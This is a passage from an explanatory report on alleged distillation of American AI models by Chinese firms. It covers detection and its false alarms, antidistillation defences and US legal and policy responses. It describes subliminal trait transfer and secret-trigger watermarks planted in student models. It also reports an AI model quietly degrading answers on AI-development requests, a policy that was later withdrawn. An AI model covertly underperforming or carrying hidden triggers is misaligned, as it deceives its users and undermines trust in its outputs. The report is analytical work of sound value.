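Here h stands for the activations and v for the shift. The shift makes the teacher favour cats and also slightly changes which digits it writes. Training an identical student on those digits pushes its activations in the same direction, so the student comes to favour cats too. When the researchers removed the shift while the teacher was writing its numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared.

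A model from another pretraining run arranges its activations differently, so training on the same digits doesn't push it towards favouring cats. Claude and Kimi come from separate pretraining runs. Kimi could learn caution from replies in which Claude is visibly cautious, but this mechanism gives no reason to expect Kimi to learn caution from code that Claude wrote.

The effect is fragile even between identical models. Nief and colleagues found that it vanished when they adjusted all of the student's weights instead of training a small add-on, a cheaper method called LoRA. A company building a flagship model would probably adjust all the weights. The effect also usually faded when the instructions at the start of the conversation differed between training and testing. One student named wolves 50.4% of the time with matching instructions and 12.9% with no instructions, compared with 8.9%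 before training.

Later work suggests that hidden transfer is possible in more cases. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) suggests that traits can become easier to detect in the student as the amount of data grows, which matters for collections as large as the alleged ones. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) extends the research beyond language models to transfer between different kinds of data. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that hidden sentiments can pass between unrelated model families through ordinary-looking text, so using a different base model doesn't block every hidden influence. But liking a person or a country is much simpler than knowing when to refuse, so this finding may not extend to safeguards.

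Subliminal learning may matter more when a company distils its own models. Moonshot distilled K3 from nine specialised versions that presumably share its pretrained base, so an unwanted trait in one of them could in principle pass to K3 through data that looks harmless.

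## How American companies and the government responded

The NSA, CISA and FBI ask American AI companies to detect distillation campaigns, subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers, and share intelligence with one another, with cloud companies and with resellers. Detection and sharing are ordinary security advice, but altering replies is more unusual because the provider would be giving a customer worse answers without saying so. Whether that is reasonable depends on how reliably the provider can distinguish distillers from other customers.

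### Detection and false alarms

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) states that a provider cannot distinguish a request meant for distillation from a legitimate one. Providers therefore look at how accounts behave. The agencies suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions that carry far more traffic than usual, and volumes that only a large company would normally need. Shared payment details and huge numbers of questions on one topic are also signs.

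Honest customers do some of these things too. A programmer may leave a coding agent running all night, and a university laboratory may pay for twenty accounts with one card. Checking also takes a lot of work. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) points out that a provider with thousands of accounts has to search enormous volumes of requests for odd patterns, and that the copiers adapt once it acts against them.

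Even a very accurate detector will mostly flag honest customers if distillers are rare. Suppose 100 of a provider's million accounts belong to distillers. A detector that catches 99% of those accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag 99 distiller accounts and about 1,000 honest ones, so only about 9% of the flagged accounts will belong to distillers.

| Distillers caught | Honest accounts wrongly flagged | Distillers flagged | Honest customers flagged | Distillers' share of flagged accounts |
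|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.01% | 60 | 100 | 38% |
| 99% | 0.001% | 99 | 10 | 91% |

The third row is probably more realistic than the second, because a provider that adjusts its detector to flag fewer honest customers will usually miss more distillers too.

The share of flagged requests that come from distillers also depends on how much traffic each account sends. Suppose each honest customer in the first row sends 20 requests a day. If each distilling account sends 850, the average on the busiest day of Alibaba's alleged campaign, distillers send about 81% of the flagged requests. If each sends six, roughly the figure for Moonshot based on Anthropic's numbers, they send only 3%.

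Linking accounts makes distillation easier to detect, because a thousand accounts with the same payment method and synchronised requests are much better evidence than one busy account. This is the main argument for companies to share intelligence, since a campaign may look small to each of them. Anthropic alleges that Z.AI collected solutions from another American company's model and had Claude grade them, so each company would have seen only half the operation. But sharing also makes mistakes more harmful, because a customer whom one provider wrongly suspects could lose access to several.

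### Replies that are harder to learn from

A provider can make its replies less useful for training by giving shallower reasoning, hiding or summarising the chain of thought, inserting mistakes, or varying the style so that a student model has no consistent pattern to imitate. These measures can also make the replies less useful to customers, who benefit from most of the same qualities that help a student model.

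Jiang tested nine such defences, using a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters as the teacher and an older Qwen model with 7 billion as the student. Jiang trained the student on 10,000 replies without trying to clean them up. The table shows four of the nine defences, with scores on MATH-500 and on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems.

| Change to the replies | Student's maths | Student's programming | Teacher's maths, as customers would see it |
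|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 78.4% |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | about 72% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | about 60% |
| Replies cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | about 68% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 12.6% |

In maths, all four changes hurt customers more than the copier. The student model performed almost as well even when nearly a third of its training examples were deliberately wrong. Similarly, the s1 team's student model learned from Gemini answers even though almost half of them were wrong.

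Removing the reasoning was the only change that did the student much harm. The teacher's accuracy fell to 12.6%, which is strange because deleting the reasoning afterwards shouldn't make a right answer wrong. The software may often have deleted the answer too, which would also have made the student's training data worse. A commercial model that hides its reasoning keeps its accuracy, and its customers mainly lose the ability to check that reasoning.

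None of the changes weakened the student model's programming, the ability that comes up most often in the allegations. Jiang suggests this is because a finished program already contains its own reasoning. But HumanEval+ tests single functions, and an agent's work on a large project might be easier to protect from distillation.

More sophisticated defences choose words specifically to mislead a student. The best known comes from Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*. The provider doesn't know which model the copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in. It works out in advance which adjustment to the proxy's weights would make the proxy worse at, say, mathematics. At each position in a reply, it compares the proxy's probability for every possible next token with the probability after a tiny step in that harmful direction:

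Δ(a) = [log q′(a) − log q(a)] / ε

Here q(a) is the proxy's ordinary probability for token a, q′(a) is its probability after the step, and ε is the size of the step. If a token becomes more likely as the proxy gets worse, then training on that token tends to make the proxy worse. The provider favours such tokens by sampling in proportion to

p(a) × exp(λΔ(a)),

where p(a) is the teacher's own probability and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher would choose between two words with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and λΔ is −0.5 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The probabilities become about 0.36 and 0.64. The customer sees the less likely but still reasonable word more often, and over thousands of tokens the copier's training data gets worse.

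Savani and colleagues used a Qwen model as the proxy and a Llama model as the student, and the defence worked even though it wasn't designed for that student. The student ended up worse than before it learned from the teacher, while the teacher still solved 70% of the problems. When they tried to get the same effect just by making the teacher's word choices more random, the teacher's score fell to 20%.

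Customers may still notice the method's side effects. In *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that it sometimes made the teacher switch languages halfway through answering an English question, or write meaningless fragments before reaching the right result. A test that marks only final answers would miss these problems. The method also has to run the proxy alongside the teacher for every token. Dao and colleagues instead train a small add-on to the teacher, with adjustable strength, and report that it greatly reduces imitation while keeping the teacher's quality close to normal.

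*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* describes a defense in which a second model rewrites the teacher's reasoning to make it poor training material without changing correct answers. Students trained on the rewritten reasoning scored below 20% on two mathematics tests, and the harm was greater for stronger students. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on one test and 22% on the other because the rewriting model corrected some of its errors. But the rewriting model had 120 billion parameters and the teacher only 7 billion. A company protecting its best model would not have a much better one to do the rewriting, and it would have to pay for a second model to process every suspect reply.

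*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) tests a defence that alters the style of replies. The student model performed much worse only when at least 75% of its training examples had been altered. At 50% or less, it did about as well as with no defence. The defence therefore needs a detector that misses few distillers, which tends to mean more false alarms. With the detector in the third row of the earlier table, a provider would give worse answers to 100 honest customers and probably gain little.

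The damage is also unlikely to last. *Antidistillation is Cheap* acknowledges limited robustness against a capable copier who adapts, and *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* found that the harm often doesn't survive further training. The agencies say that the accused firms have sophisticated quality checks for detecting such countermeasures, but a wrongly suspected customer almost certainly has no such checks.

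Watermarking may be a better use of altered replies. In the experiments on rewriting, the researchers hid an arbitrary association in 10% of the teacher's replies, so that a student trained on them would give a particular response to a secret trigger. With 20 test questions, they detected the mark in at least 99% of trials for all three students. The false alarm rate was 2% for one student and zero for the others. Finding such a mark in a firm's model would be direct evidence that the model was trained on the provider's replies, which the public case against the six firms lacks. An innocent developer could also pick up the mark by training on replies that customers posted online, so a provider would want a different mark for each group of suspect accounts.

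### The silent safeguard Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic had already tried something close to what the agencies recommend, but dropped it within days. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's 319-page system document disclosed that the model would quietly perform worse on requests related to developing frontier language models. Anthropic would do this by changing the prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings, according to 赵's *被骂翻了！Anthropic认错*, a Chinese account of a WIRED report. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of customer organisations.

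The policy covered help with building AI models, not distillation as such. Anthropic had said it would switch customers suspected of distillation to Claude Opus 4.8 and tell them. But the reasons for secrecy were similar. Anthropic argued that hidden safeguards are harder to find and bypass, so it can aim them more narrowly.

The policy infuriated researchers. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it shockingly hostile to degrade machine-learning work without telling the user, and thought this would also hinder AI safety research. Will Brown of Prime Intellect compared it to pulling up the ladder. He added that developers would be unable to tell whether they had broken a rule, and that outside organisations' tests of Claude's safety and reliability might be affected. Dent (2026), in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, reported Anthropic's reversal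 on 11 June, two days after Fable 5's release. Anthropic apologised, said it had struck the wrong balance, and promised to tell customers when it refused a request or passed it to a weaker model.

Anthropic said the change required it to block a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones, because people can probe a visible safeguard more easily. Customers get more interruptions but know when they happen, and can complain or take their business elsewhere. That seems better for nearly everyone except the provider.

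Three months later the agencies recommended silent changes anyway. The Next Web reports that they also proposed that providers inform legitimate researchers, but this doesn't help much with false alarms. A provider wouldn't alter its replies to a customer it knew was a legitimate researcher. Customers it had misjudged would still get worse answers "with no way to know". Registering researchers in advance would protect established universities better than a student or a small company, and would be of little use to a tester who needs to see what ordinary customers see.

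### What the law offers

The providers' clearest legal claim is breach of contract. Their terms of service forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models, and the providers don't offer the service in China. But the company that trained the competing model may never have accepted those terms if it bought access through a reseller under someone else's name. The provider would have to prove who was behind the accounts, then collect damages from a company whose assets are mostly in China. It would also have to show how much it lost. If the company paid for every token, the provider's loss is future business, which is hard to prove.

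A copyright claim would be even weaker. American law protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed for AI-generated art in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). Much of a chatbot's output has no human author. The providers' terms also generally give customers whatever rights exist in the replies, so a provider would be suing over text it doesn't own. A provider might not even want to win, since a ruling that training on somebody's text infringes copyright would help the authors who are suing the AI companies.

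Trade secret law fits some of the alleged conduct. A chain of thought that the provider deliberately hides might be a trade secret, though a reply sold to the public is unlikely to be one. The Defend Trade Secrets Act doesn't treat reverse engineering as improper, which helps a copier who only studies what a product does. A provider has a stronger claim if the customer lied to get access, because the Act treats misrepresentation as improper.

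Liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main law on computer access, also depends on how a company gained access to the model. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone entitled to obtain information from a computer doesn't break this law by using that information for a forbidden purpose. A paying customer who trains a model on Claude's replies therefore probably hasn't committed a computer crime. A company that uses false identities or stolen access keys to return after Anthropic has banned it is much more likely to have committed one.

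*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports that the White House, in its April memorandum NSTM-4, considers both of these acts inadequate against large-scale extraction. Part of the problem is that new American laws don't make it easier to sue in Beijing. Much of the appeal of sanctions is that they avoid the courts.

### The charge of double standards

The American companies trained their own models on an enormous amount of other people's work, usually without asking. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026), which covered the July accusation against Moonshot, called the question of who ultimately owns the data in AI systems "fraught". Lawsuits from media organisations, artists and other creators were still going in October. A company that defends learning from published text as fair in court is in an awkward position when it tells Congress that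 learning from its own text is theft.

China's Commerce Ministry also says that American companies distil Chinese models. But developers can get answers to train on from an open-weight model such as GLM without using a false name.

The usual reply to both complaints is therefore that fraudulent access makes the difference. This is a good answer to the ministry but only a partial answer to the authors, some of whom also object to how the companies got their work, including from pirate libraries. A website owner's wish not to be copied deserves about as much respect as Anthropic's. The reply does establish a narrower offence. If the wrong is using false identities and stolen cards and returning after a ban, the government should punish those acts. A rule against distillation in general would catch many people who had done none of them.

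### Washington's measures since April

The White House acted first with NSTM-4, which Michael Kratsios issued on 23 April 2026. According to Uren, the administration promised to share information about distillation campaigns, help companies coordinate, help develop best practices, and "explore a range of measures" to hold the perpetrators accountable. The State Department then told its diplomats by cable to raise the matter with their host governments, and said it had sent Beijing a démarche, a formal diplomatic protest. The Chinese embassy called the accusations "pure slander".

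Uren thought these steps reasonable but weak, and compared them with two decades of ineffective American complaints about stolen intellectual property. He mainly criticized the memorandum for not mentioning tighter controls on chip exports, which he considers the government's most effective tool. Trump's upcoming visit to Beijing, where Axios reported he was expected to seek economic concessions, may explain the omission. September's advisory also came out shortly before a planned summit, but it was aimed at six companies and proposed no penalties.

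The providers' counts do not show that the April measures reduced the traffic. In February, Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges to three firms. It later attributed more than 151 million to Alibaba alone for May to July. Some of the increase may be due to better detection.

The main proposal in Congress is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283. It would create a public list of foreign companies that extract American models and provide a basis for sanctions against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it without objection by late July, according to 何. 何 also describes the criticism that the bill relies heavily on breaches of terms of service, which private companies write and can change whenever they like. Another criticism is that the bill requires little evidence before a company is named, so the government might repeat what an American competitor has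 told it.

Critics want the bill to apply only to cases involving both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, to make the government publish a summary of the evidence for each accusation, and to protect open-source development and safety research. These changes are sensible, and the requirement to publish evidence would be particularly useful because the September advisory names six companies without explaining how the agencies linked any of them to the accounts.

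In October, the Republican Pat Harrigan and the Democrat George Whitesides proposed a second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing on which open models depend. No official document has yet done this clearly.

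Harrigan fears that China is choosing to stay six to twelve months behind and copy for 5% to 10% of the cost, saving its money to overtake American companies if their funding falters. His estimate of the gap is on the high side, as most recent estimates put it between three and seven months. His theory is also hard to reconcile with the accused firms' efforts to get more chips, which they would hardly need if they were content to stay behind.

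On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China published a joint report after a seven-month investigation. They recommended sharing more threat information and imposing "costs" for illicit extraction. They treat fraudulent harvesting of American models as something federal investigations have found, and cite the September advisory among their sources. The committees also received classified briefings, but their public report mostly repeats the agencies' accusation and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

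The chairmen's larger worry is that American businesses are adopting Chinese open-weight models. They compare this with the adoption of Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress eventually spent $5 billion to replace. They want an American alternative and better records of which models companies run. They also found that American firms help supply training data for Chinese models, which no safeguard against fraudulent accounts would stop.

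Neither the bill nor new sanctions seem to have taken effect by mid-November. In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, an article in a student journal, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass H.R. 8283 and the government to put the labs involved in distillation on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The list names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American technology. Hansen argues that such measures would give the United States time to develop its models safely.

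Z.AI's experience suggests that the Entity List alone would do little to stop distillation. The Commerce Department put the company, then called Zhipu, on the list in January 2025 over its alleged role in China's military modernisation. Anthropic says the company was extracting Claude's reasoning on a large scale 17 months later. The list can make chips harder to buy, but a firm that already uses false names to reach Claude isn't relying on an export licence that the list could take away.
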